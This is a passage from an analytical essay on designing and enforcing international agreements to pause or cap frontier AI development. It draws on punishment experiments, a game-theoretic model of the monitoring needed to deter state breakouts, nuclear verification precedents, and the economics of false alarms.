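These players could punish a partner only by defecting themselves. Other experiments use public-goods games, in which group members decide how much to put into a common pool and can then pay to fine each other. In *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak (2009) put 132 people from Boston-area universities in groups of four that changed after every round. Each person had 20 tokens per round, and each token put in the pool returned 0.4 tokens to every member. A member could spend one token to take three from another. Some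 participants learned after each round how much others had fined them, while the rest found out only after ten rounds.

A ten-round delay did not appear to remove the deterrent. People contributed 60–65% of their tokens when the fines stayed hidden, compared with 35–45% when they saw the fines immediately. This does not show that hiding fines improves behaviour, because only two of the six sessions used visible fines, and one of those had roughly the same contributions as a hidden-fine session held that day. Differences between the groups who came on different days may explain part of the gap.

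A smaller experiment supports that conclusion. *The joint benefits of observed and unobserved social sanctions* (Glöckner, Kube and Nicklisch, 2014) describes a similar game played by 92 people, mostly Bonn students, in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. Contributions did not differ significantly between groups with immediate fines and groups whose fines took effect only at the end, but with seven or eight groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Groups that could use both kinds of fine contributed significantly more than groups with only one, although the limit on total fines was the same. An agreement could copy this by combining a small immediate measure, such as suspending a visit or a shipment, with a larger penalty later.

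Delay can still make punishment wasteful. In the experiment in *When punishment strikes late* (Waichman and Stenzel, 2019), players fined each other, and the fines took effect five rounds later. The fines still raised cooperation considerably, but the gain justified the cost only when players could clearly connect a fine with what they had done earlier. States can make that connection clear by publishing the finding along with the sanction. *Why do you keep punishing me?*, an online experiment with a simulated shared resource, had less favourable results, including lower payoffs from peer punishment when delays were longer.

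*Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it matters if the verdict or the penalty comes late, using 296 participants at Harvard's laboratory. Participants guessed which of 32 cards the computer had drawn and earned 10 units for a correct guess and 4 for a wrong one. Four times, they could cheat by looking at the card. Cheaters had a 25% chance of being caught, and those caught were fined 10 units and suspended for one round. Cheating could also reduce a donation to charity.

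| Timing of the verdict | Timing of the penalty after cheating | Share of opportunities in which people cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Same round | 1 round | 38.2% |
| Same round | 3 rounds | 53.2% |
| 2 rounds later | 3 rounds | 50.4% |
| 2 rounds later | 5 rounds | 37.5% |

When the verdict was immediate, people cheated more if the penalty came three rounds later instead of one, as the formula suggests. But people with the longest delay cheated no more than those with none. Buckenmaier and colleagues suggest that a long wait for the verdict can itself be unpleasant enough to deter cheating, but this does not explain the third row, where people also waited for the verdict.

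The penalty in this experiment was too small to deter someone who cared only about money. An honest guess earned about 4.2 units on average, and cheating earned 5.8 more. With a 25% chance of detection, deterrence required a penalty of about 23, but the fine and the lost round together cost about 14. Most people in the first group still did not cheat, perhaps because of the charity or because they disliked breaking rules. Other people are less restrained when they expect to escape punishment. *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* (Sousa, 2010) found that sanctions can fail to promote cooperation when enforcement is unlikely.

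None of these experiments measures the discounting that matters to a state. The delays lasted seconds or minutes, and participants in the card game received all their money at the end of the session no matter when they were fined. The results therefore depend on attention, memory, anger and dread. A foreign ministry can use its files and lawyers to connect a sanction with a violation two years earlier, and a government may not feel anxious while it waits for a verdict. A government may also be less willing to punish at its own expense than an angry student in an experiment.

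### What raises the discount rate

The penalties in the table above depend heavily on r, which a designer cannot observe directly. Part of r is ordinary impatience, but people in cooperative settings can look much more impatient than they are. Kölle (2018) reports implied discount rates of about 50% in a public-goods experiment with delayed benefits. These rates are much higher than people usually show in decisions they make alone, partly because participants expected others to cooperate less when the benefits came later.

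Leaders may also ignore what happens after they leave office. Suppose a president has M months left, cares about nothing beyond them and does not otherwise discount the future. Violating brings the president g for L months and costs b for the remaining M − L months, so the threat to end cooperation deters only if

M ≥ L(1 + g/b).

With the nine-month lag of the running example, M must be at least 13.5 months. In the last year of such a president's term, the threat would not work at all, and a one-off penalty would have to arrive before the president left. This is the worst case, because real leaders usually care somewhat about their successors, their party and their reputation, and officials who expect to stay may resist a violation.

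Elections can lengthen a leader's horizon as well as shorten it. Sahuguet and Conconi's *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* modelled two countries whose leaders have limited terms that end at different times. Full cooperation was sustainable only if the leaders could run again. Conconi and Sahuguet's later version, *Policymakers' Horizon and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, found that the hope of re-election could even make cooperation easier than it would be between leaders who stayed in office forever. Voters who remember mainly recent events complicate this, because they can give leaders a reason to collude to win re-election. By this reasoning, a US president in a second term, who cannot run again, is harder to deter than one in a first term.

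Short horizons may nevertheless help an agreement attract members. Politicians often want future governments to show restraint without restraining themselves, and a treaty lets them bind their successors. *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, by Harstad and Kessler, models environmental agreements and finds that this inconsistency increases the number of countries that sign, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. A government's short horizon could therefore make it both eager to join an AI agreement and hard to deter from breaking it later.

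Technological change also adds to r, because better algorithms could make a cap on computing power pointless. If members expect the cap to remain useful for three years on average, with the same chance of becoming useless each month, that adds about 2.8% per month to r. If ordinary impatience adds 0.4% and the risk of political collapse adds 1%, the total is 4.2%, and the longest lag at which the threat of ending cooperation still deters violations falls from 110 months to about 26.

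Members can reduce this effect by making penalties enforceable after the agreement ends. With r at 4.2%, a 12-month lag and a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must be 15.6 if it ends with the agreement. If the violator would still have to pay afterward, only the 0.4% for impatience would discount the penalty, and 9.9 would be enough. Members could arrange this by depositing money in advance with a neutral bank, if the contract covered violations discovered after the cap had lapsed.

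Expected progress can also make the future more important. If AI becomes more powerful every month, the danger of a race may grow, which would increase the benefit of mutual compliance. If b and g both grew by 2% per month, a discount rate of 5% would act like one of 3%, and the longest tolerable lag would rise from 22 months to 37. But if only g grew, because a secret lead became more valuable while the perceived danger stayed the same, the longest tolerable lag would shrink.

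## Checking whether a response can come before a violation is decisive

The penalties calculated so far offset gains that stop when the penalty arrives, but a secret training run may give Country 1 a lead that it keeps. If that lead is worth 0.5 per month forever, the violation is worth 50 today at a monthly discount rate of 1%. A penalty that is certain to arrive after nine months must be at least 55 to deter the violation. If the gains ended when the penalty arrived, 4.7 would be enough.

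The other members might be able to impose a penalty of 55 while Country 1 still depends on their trade and chips. A breakout could end that dependence. A country with a much stronger AI system than anyone else might replace the imports it lost, disable its rivals' data centres or threaten them in return. Nobody knows how large a lead that would take. Once Country 1 has such a lead, the largest penalty the others can impose falls to around zero. Writing a larger penalty into the treaty does not deter Country 1, because it does not expect the others to be able to impose it.

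A response to this kind of breakout works only if it takes effect within the response window, so D + ℓ must be no longer than w. When the lag is partly random, deterrence depends on the probability of meeting that deadline. Suppose that in the running example a successful breakout is permanently worth 1.5 per month to Country 1, compared with 1 for complying and 0 for a race that Country 2 joins in time. If Country 2 responds in time with probability P, a breakout is worth 1.5(1 − P) per month on average, ignoring the small gains made before the response. Complying is at least as good if P is one third or more.

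Suppose also that w is four months, a response takes three, and inspectors visit at random every six months on average and always find a violation. They then have only a 15% chance of arriving in the first month, as they must for the response to be in time. Doubling the number of visits raises the chance to 28%, which is still too low. Cutting the response time from three months to one raises it to 39%, which is enough. When the window is short, preparing the response in advance can improve the chance more than adding inspections.

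### A game between a leader and a follower

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this test to an agreement in which a leading country and a follower pause frontier AI development for 36 months. The example is based partly on the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's example, each country faces four possible outcomes.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff | Calculation |
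|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause (C) | 2.5 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond in time (T) | 3.2 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
| Both countries race (R) | 1.0 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

In these calculations, survival is worth 1 to a country. Strategic control is worth another 4 to a country that holds it alone, or 2 to each country if they share it equally. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both values is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

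The leader first proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring and then chooses whether to pause or advance in secret. When only one advances, monitoring produces an average of m findings per month. The findings are always true, and both countries see them. If a finding arrives within the window, the compliant country can restart its development, and both end up with the racing payoff of 1.0. If none arrives in time, the violator gets 3.2 and the other country gets 0.6.

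The threat to restart deters only if the compliant country would carry it out. In this example it would, because restarting gives it a payoff of 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. Restarting regains it half of strategic control. That half is worth 2, and the country has a 60% chance of surviving, so the expected gain is 1.2. But restarting also adds 0.6 in costs, and the country loses another 0.2 because a race between two countries is more dangerous than an advance by one.

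That comparison depends on how dangerous a race is. With the other numbers unchanged, a compliant country would rather wait than restart if a race carried more than a 53% chance of catastrophe. A violator that knew this would have no reason to fear being found out. Governments that fear a race enough to agree to a pause may therefore find it hard to threaten to restart.

### How much monitoring deters, and how much the countries will pay for

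If findings arrive at random at rate m, the chance that none arrives within w months is e^(−mw). A country that advances secretly gets T in that case and R otherwise. Complying is at least as good if

C ≥ e^(−mw)·T + (1 − e^(−mw))·R.

The cost of monitoring does not appear because the country has paid it either way. Subtracting R from both sides gives e^(−mw)(T − R) ≤ C − R, and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

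m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)).

The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. Here it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, the countries need about 0.032 findings per month, so an undisturbed violation would go unnoticed for 31 months on average. Halving the window doubles the rate they need.

Each country pays η for every unit of m, and Gan sets η at 27. A country joins only if C − ηm is at least R, so the most monitoring that both will accept is

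m ≤ (C − R)/η = 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056 findings per month.

This is the earlier participation condition applied to the cost of monitoring, before subtracting losses from false alarms. Both limits on m can be met only if w is at least ξη/(C − R), which is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost the countries more than they gain from the agreement.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

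The follower in Gan's example starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up methods developed by the leader. In a simplified version, its own research closes a fixed amount a of the capability gap each month, and diffusion closes a fraction k of whatever gap remains. If the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

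(1/k) ln(1 + kG/a) months.

Diffusion weakens as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. In the full calibration, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month lead. If the follower cheats on the pause, the leader has those 12 months to detect this and restart, so w is the catch-up time minus the implementation delay ℓ.

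The pause stops both countries from training stronger models but not from adding chips. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months, while research capacity doubles every year because it has diminishing returns to computing power. A secret programme that starts later therefore catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings per month needed | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
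|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

If the response is immediate, catch-up time falls to the critical level of 6.89 months at month 18.9, and the countries can sustain cooperation only until then. At month 24, they could still buy enough monitoring to deter a breakout, but each would be left with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get by racing.

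Comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal this, since the gap between them stays the same throughout the pause. A fixed standard for detection can also become inadequate as the pause goes on. If the follower starts cheating at month 12, it catches up 8.6 months later. Inspectors who find the violation ten months after it began would be too late, even though they would meet a one-year standard that was adequate at the start of the pause.

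A one-month delay in implementing a response moves the last supportable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. Interpolating between Gan's figures puts it at about month 7 for the three-month delay in the running example. A required notice period for leaving a treaty could have the same effect. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country also had to give four months' notice before restarting in response to a violation, cooperation in Gan's example would last only until about month 4. An agreement can avoid this by letting members suspend their own limits as soon as there is a finding.

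Halving the cost of monitoring has an even larger effect, keeping cooperation supportable until month 31.8. By then, so little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. Doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. If computing power doubled every three months, cooperation would be supportable only until month 10.9, even with an immediate response. So in this model, an agreement that also froze the stock of chips would stop the window from shrinking, but it would first have to solve the problem of hidden chips.

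### Deterring a breakout is different from preventing one

At the lowest level of monitoring that deters a breakout, the leader has only a 1 − e^(−0.383), or about 32%, chance of finding one in time. This is enough to deter because a violator that is found falls from 3.2 to 1.0, and a 32% chance of that cancels the expected gain. But a country that tries anyway succeeds 68% of the time.

To keep the chance that a breakout succeeds below β, members need m to be at least ln(1/β)/w. Keeping it below 10% with a 12-month window requires 0.19 findings per month, which is six times the rate that deters a breakout and more than three times the highest rate members would pay for. The highest rate they would pay for at the start of the pause gives only a 49% chance of finding a breakout in time. Monitoring would have to cost less than a third of Gan's figure before both countries would accept enough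 of it to raise that chance to 90%.

The difference matters because a government may not weigh the odds as the model assumes. It may overestimate its ability to hide, or value a lead more than its rivals suspect. A military service or a company might also start a forbidden run without its government's approval. The result also leaves little room for error about the value of a successful breakout, which the model sets at 3.2. If that value is above 3.9 and the other payoffs are unchanged, cooperation cannot be supported even on the first day. A designer who worries that a single successful breakout would be catastrophic should set monitoring by the probability of catching a breakout, and treat the deterrence threshold as a minimum.

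### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower that relies on its own research is harder to deter than one that copies, because its progress does not slow as it approaches the leader. If diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, and the gap is still six months, catch-up time at the start falls from 12 months to 7.6, and cooperation can be supported only until month 2.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no diffusion would catch up in only 4.4 months. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would pay for that unless the cost fell. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

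Gan also calculates how large the leader's head start must be for an agreement to begin when the follower relies entirely on its own research. It must be 11.6 months if the two have equal computing power, 7.3 months if the follower has half as much and 4.9 months if it has a quarter as much. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. On those numbers, an agreement would narrowly fail to begin if China had half as much computing power as the United States, though diffusion or different payoffs would change the answer.

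When the two countries also have equal capability, catch-up time is no longer a useful measure, since any secret progress puts the violator ahead. The window then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Suppose it takes as much progress as a country makes in the first 12 months at full speed. Because research capacity doubles every year in the example, a secret programme that starts d months into the pause needs

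w = 12 log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months

to make that much progress. This is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two years, and cooperation is supportable until month 12.4. If six months' progress were decisive, it would never be supportable. If a violator needed the equivalent of 18 months, it would be supportable until month 22.8.

Equal strength is not always worse, however. In the main example, each country expects half of strategic control if the two race. If the leader expects 55% instead, the follower has less to gain from sharing control under the agreement and more to gain from a breakout, so the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the follower expects 55%, the date moves to month 25.7. A leader that wants the pause to last may therefore have to offer the weaker side something extra for complying.

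### Buying time with matched safety research

Countries would cooperate for longer if they gained more from it. Gan considers an agreement that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader during the pause, with inspectors verifying both the research and the pause. The requirement lapses if either country breaks out, so it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout safer.

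In Gan's simulation, matched research lowers the probability of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, or by 32%. Applying the same percentage cut to the 10% risk assumed in the game lowers that risk to 6.8% and raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. The temptation to break out falls, and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring. The critical window shrinks from 6.89 months to 5.44, so cooperation can be supported until month 25.5. Matched research still has a benefit if verifying it raises the cost of monitoring by as much as 27%.

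The size of that benefit depends on how the simulation's result is applied to the game. A 32% cut in risk is 0.7 percentage points in the simulation but 3.2 points in the game, where the assumed risk is much higher. Each point of reduction extends cooperation by about two months. If matched research lowered the risk in the game by 0.7 points, it would extend cooperation by about a month and a half rather than six and a half months.

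### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs, and no evidence determines how much a government values survival or strategic control. The assumed risks are also much lower than those in the simulation, where a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather wait than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters one. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. The threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4.

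Lower risks do not solve the problem. If development at full speed carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of the 75% in the main simulation, the threat to restart would be credible from the beginning. But the countries would have less reason to avoid a race, and at the original monitoring cost, cooperation would last only until month 0.1. The figure of 18.9 months is therefore a poor guide to how long a real agreement could last. The relationship between the window, the temptation and the cost of monitoring is more reliable because it does not depend on these numbers.

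The game also leaves out false findings. The risk of starting a race by mistake lowers the value of joining and makes a government hesitate before it restarts, which adds to ℓ. Findings in the game are public, so the compliant country never has to persuade anyone, and the dates would come earlier if it had to.

Gan solves the game for one review date at a time, with the same payoffs at each. Regular renewals could help sustain the pause, since countries that expect to keep cooperating have more to lose. They could also hurt, because if both governments foresee that cooperation will fail after month 19, the pause is worth less to them from the start, and the last date at which it can be sustained may come even earlier. The game also ignores discounting, which would weaken deterrence.

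The most important assumption is that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it. In Gan's own calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake a leader that waits the full 36 months. But once ahead, the follower has no one to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If what matters is building this AI first, the breakout fails even without a response. The shrinking window is a danger mainly if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the violator can use it to attack the leader's data centres.

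The leader might also break out, and Gan simply assumes that the follower would then have 12 months to respond. If this window also shrinks as computing power grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the last supportable date moves up to month 12.4.

Even when every condition holds, both countries may race. If one expects the other to advance secretly, its payoff from pausing is 1.0 if a finding arrives in time and 0.6 if not. At the minimum level of monitoring, the average payoff is about 0.73, less than the 1.0 it would get by racing. Monitoring therefore makes cooperation possible but does not by itself make either side expect it. Governments might need to take visible early steps, such as opening their data centres to inspectors before the pause begins, to persuade each other that they intend to comply.

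### What nuclear inspectors do about the same problem

Nuclear arms control has used a test like this for decades. A 1989 American assessment of verification for the START treaty, which Gan cites, treated collecting information, judging its strategic significance and taking timely countermeasures as separate tasks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, goes further by putting numbers on timely detection. It starts from the *conversion time*, the time a country would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming everything else is ready. Its 2001 safeguards glossary gives both the conversion times and the goals for detecting a diversion.

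| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals apply to countries where the agency has not concluded that all nuclear material and activities have been declared. It may allow itself more time in other countries. The IAEA's 2022 edition keeps the same conversion times and defines detection time as the time available to detect a step on the path to a bomb.

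The goals leave no time for a response. For the most dangerous materials, the agency could meet its goal and still find the diversion only after the parts were finished. In the other two rows, the goal equals the longest estimated conversion time. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) considers the estimate of 7–10 days reasonable because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. It also points out that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a country, or for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council.

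Inspectors do not always meet the goals either. FDD (2017), a publication of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that in 2000 the agency fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of the facilities with plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar material. When the agency plans its sampling of nuclear material, it aims for a 90% probability of detection where it wants high assurance and 20% where low assurance is enough, usually with false alarms at 5% or less. The lower target is below the 32% that deters in Gan's example, but the two are not directly comparable because a country diverting material also has to evade cameras, seals and other checks.

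An AI agreement could follow nuclear practice and require the most frequent inspections where a violator could finish soonest. But the nuclear record also shows that frequent inspections are not enough if an agreement lets countries keep material they could turn into a weapon in days.

### Making the window longer by design

Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran focused mainly on lengthening the time available to respond to a violation. They used *breakout time*, the time Iran would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon if it broke its commitments. The White House said the deal would extend breakout time from two or three months to at least a year for the first decade.

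JINSA (2022), an American advocacy group on security policy, explains that breakout time depends on the size and enrichment level of the uranium stockpile and on the number and efficiency of the centrifuges. The deal limited all of these. Iran had to cut its stockpile by 98% and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%. It could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, the limits on centrifuges and the stockpile together gave a breakout time of more than a year if nobody noticed the effort. JINSA warns that a breakout time below two months could be too short for the United States and its partners to detect an attempt and respond effectively.

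With a year, inspectors could take a month to find a violation and governments would still have 11 months to act, including by restoring sanctions. The extra time came from limits on equipment and material that inspectors could count, and did not require faster inspectors or better evidence.

The window for responding to Iran would also shrink, because the deal's limits were due to expire. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that even if Iran complied fully, breakout time would fall to about ten weeks from the thirteenth year and to less than three weeks by the sixteenth. President Obama acknowledged that it would eventually fall "almost down to zero", as Iran Watch's *The Iran Deal* reports. The negotiators knew these dates in advance. But in Gan's example, the window shrinks while the agreement's terms stay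 the same, and members have to measure the growth of computing power to know how much time is left.

A proposal from September 2026 would design an AI pause around breakout time, which is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted systems to dangerous ones. Dangerous systems include any that could improve themselves without human help or enable biological attacks. Members would limit AI capability so that breakout takes two to three years. That estimate could easily be wrong, so the aim is to be confident of at least one year. Members could reach the same breakout time with different combinations of limits, for example by allowing a stronger model but fewer chips. If somebody published a more efficient training method, members would lower the permitted capability or the number of chips to restore the margin.

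Breakout time is much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. Having half the uranium for a bomb does not make it quicker to enrich the rest, but a more capable AI system can speed up the research that leads to the next one. The last part of a breakout may therefore take much less time than the first. Members would have to agree on a forecast of AI progress, and each would have reason to favour one under which its own systems were allowed.

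The proposal might also require members to give up systems they already have. If dangerous systems are only one or two years away, as the proposal suggests, a margin of two to three years means deleting today's most advanced models. Deletion would work only for models whose developers have kept the trained parameters private, because anyone can keep a copy of a model released for download. The best downloadable model therefore limits how much time members can gain.

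## Deciding whether to punish on uncertain evidence

The penalty formula assumed that honest members never trigger an alarm, and the findings in Gan's game are always true. Real evidence about AI development will often leave doubt about whether a country broke the agreement. Members who punish only proven violations let a country escape any penalty when its violation can't be proved, but punishing on suspicion will sometimes penalize a country that complied.

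### Why firms start price wars when nobody has cheated

Economists have studied this problem in price-fixing cartels, whose members agree to produce less so that the price stays high. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a member secretly sells more but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore choose a trigger price in advance. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all abandon the agreed limits for a set time and then return to them.

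No firm in this model cheats, because the prospect of a price war makes cheating unprofitable. Every price war therefore follows a fall in demand, and firms that understand the arrangement know this when they start one. They start it anyway, because if they didn't respond to low prices, each of them could overproduce and blame weak demand.

Two countries that answered every alarm with a temporary race would be in the same position. If the threat deterred both of them, every alarm would be false, and both governments would be tempted to ignore alarms. But a country that expected its rival to ignore them would gain by cheating. Members therefore have to consider how much more often alarms would occur if someone cheated. They cannot rely only on the probability that someone did cheat, as a criminal court would, because that probability is always low in an agreement that works.

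### What false alarms cost

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce calculated the cost of false alarms for patient players who all see the same signal. Suppose that the signal reveals a violation but not which country is responsible. Each month, an alarm occurs with probability q if both countries comply and p if one violates. After an alarm, both race for a while, which costs each of them X in lost benefits. A violator gains g and raises the chance of this loss by p − q, so violating does not pay if

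(p − q)X ≥ g.

The smallest loss that deters is X = g/(p − q). Honest countries also suffer it whenever there is a false alarm, which happens with probability q each month, so false alarms cost them q·g/(p − q) per month on average. Dividing the top and bottom by q turns this into g/(l − 1), where l is the likelihood ratio p/q. An honest country is left with an average monthly payoff of

v = b − g/(l − 1).

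Here b is what the country would get if there were no false alarms. The violation gain g reduces v because a stronger temptation requires a longer race, which honest countries also have to go through. The term l − 1 measures how much a violation raises the frequency of alarms. If l is 6, a violation adds five alarms for every one that would have occurred anyway. The agreement is worth having only if v is positive, so l must be greater than 1 + g/b, which is 1.5 in the running example.

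| p | q | l | Loss needed to deter (X) | Monthly cost of false alarms | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 6 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 15% | 2 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 35% | 25% | 1.4 | 5 | 1.25 | Fails |

If q is 5%, honest countries have a false alarm every 20 months on average. A race of a little over two months is enough to deter violations, so honest countries spend about a tenth of their time racing. If q is 15%, they comply for nearly seven months on average and then race for about seven months.

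The test with p at 35% catches the most violations, but no punishment X makes an agreement workable with it. Doubling X from 5 to 10 would make violations less attractive, but it would also raise the expected loss from false alarms from 1.25 to 2.5 per month. If X were reduced to 4, false alarms would still cancel the agreement's whole benefit of 1, and a violator would expect to lose only 0.4 from a violation that gains it 0.5.

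The formula for v does not include the discount rate. *Lectures 5–6*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky 2024), shows that once players are patient enough for the threat to work, more patience does not increase the best payoff they can reach with penalties that hit everyone alike. The threat of a future race deters a more patient country more strongly, but that country also suffers more from the races that false alarms will start. Delaying a penalty is similarly neutral. A one-off penalty that takes effect nine months after the alarm must be about 9% larger to deter at a discount rate of 1% a month, but honest countries discount it by the same proportion.

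Ending the agreement permanently after one alarm is much more wasteful than racing temporarily. With q at 5%, an honest pair would keep their agreement for 20 months on average. Averaged over the whole future at a discount rate of 1%, the agreement would be worth 0.17 per month instead of 0.9.

### How much proof to demand

Members can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before they respond, but they will then miss more violations. Suppose they combine satellite images and electricity records into a monthly score that is normally distributed. A violation by either country raises the average score by half a standard deviation. Members race whenever the score passes a threshold they set in advance.

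| Bar, in standard deviations above the honest average | p | q | v if the threat deters | X needed | Largest X available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 47 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.74 | 11.4 | 74 |
| 3 | 0.62% | 0.13% | 0.86 | 103 | 86 |

The last column shows each country's loss from racing forever, v/r, with r at 1%. Raising the alarm threshold from one standard deviation to two halves the losses from false alarms. Requiring three would in practice permit violations, because a violation would set off an alarm only about once in 160 months, and even the threat of a permanent race would be too weak to deter it.

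How much proof members can demand therefore depends on how severely they can punish. If the largest penalty they could impose were 10, as in an earlier example, even a threshold of two standard deviations would be too high, and they would have to lower it and accept more false alarms. A coalition with strong sanctions can wait for better evidence, as long as it still acts within the response window.

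### Alarms and missing reports

An alarm is evidence that appears more often when someone cheats, such as a whistleblower's report or an unregistered chip. Other evidence appears more often when everyone complies. For example, auditors are more likely to account for every chip in a country if the country has hidden none. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed that the difference between these two kinds of evidence matters a great deal when members respond often.

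Suppose such an audit succeeds in 30% of months if both countries comply and in 5% if one of them is cheating. Success is then six times as likely under compliance, the same ratio as for the best alarm above. But to punish cheating, members have to respond when no audit succeeds, which happens in 95% of months with a violation and 70% of months without one. The likelihood ratio for a month without a success is only 95/70, or about 1.36, which is too low to support an agreement.

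More frequent reviews make a missing success even weaker evidence of cheating. If members reviewed the evidence four times a month, the ratio for a missing success would fall to 1.08, because most reviews would find nothing new whether or not anyone was cheating. The ratio for the alarm would rise slightly, from 6 to 6.7. As the time between reviews shrinks towards zero, alarms can still sustain cooperation, but occasional good news cannot sustain any if the penalty falls on everyone.

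Members can use routine compliance reports as alarms, because a missing report is evidence of a violation. Suppose a laboratory must file its training records on the first of each month. If honest laboratories miss 1% of deadlines and violators miss 10%, a missing report has a likelihood ratio of 10, and v is 0.94. If honest laboratories miss 20% and violators miss 28%, the ratio is 1.4, and a missing report is too weak a signal to rely on.

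An agreement should therefore require reports that an honest member can nearly always deliver on time, and members should treat a missing one as serious. Requiring an ambitious proof of compliance that honest members often fail to produce would be risky. The reports also have to be hard to fake. If a violator can invent a convincing log every month, it will miss no more deadlines than anyone else, and members would learn nothing from a missing report.

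It also matters whether evidence arrives suddenly or builds up gradually. Wolitzky describes a model by Sannikov and Skrzypacz in which two firms keep adjusting their output while watching a noisy market price. The more often the firms can adjust, the less they learn from each new price, and when they can adjust very often, threats of price wars cannot sustain any collusion.

The monthly score behaves in the same way. If members reviewed it four times a month with the bar at two standard deviations, each reading would be noisier, and v would fall from 0.74 to 0.34. With daily reviews, no bar would work, because a low bar would produce too many false alarms and a high one would catch violations so rarely that even a permanent race would not deter them. Members could collect readings for longer before acting, but they would then respond later.

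Sudden events are more useful than gradual readings to members who need to act quickly. A whistleblower's report can support either of two punishments, a race that hurts everyone or a fine that one member pays to another. When members act very often, gradual readings can support only the fine.

### Evidence that shows who cheated

A fine requires evidence of who cheated. Suppose Country 1 paid Country 2 after every alarm, although either could have caused it. Country 1 would have a reason to comply, but Country 2 could violate the agreement, set off the alarm and collect the money. When the evidence points equally to both countries, they can deter each other only through penalties that leave both worse off.

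Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that better evidence can remove this loss. Their main condition is that a deviation by one player never produces exactly the same probabilities of public signals as a deviation by another. Players can then shift value from a suspected cheat to someone else instead of destroying it. If they care enough about the future, they can come as close as they like to the payoffs of full cooperation, even though the signals remain noisy.

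In the running example, suppose that each country has its own alarm, with p at 30% and q at 5%, and that a country pays the other 2 whenever its own alarm goes off. An honest country pays 0.1 per month on average and receives 0.1, so it keeps the full benefit of 1. A violator pays 0.6 on average, which is 0.5 more than an honest country pays and cancels its gain of 0.5. Each country prefers to pay when its alarm goes off, because refusing would end the agreement and it would lose future benefits worth 100 at a discount rate of 1%.

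Even the test that failed earlier works if each country has its own test. With p at 35% and q at 25%, the fine has to be 5. An honest country then pays an average of 1.25 per month and receives the same amount. A poor test that identifies a suspect can therefore help honest members more than a much better test that does not.

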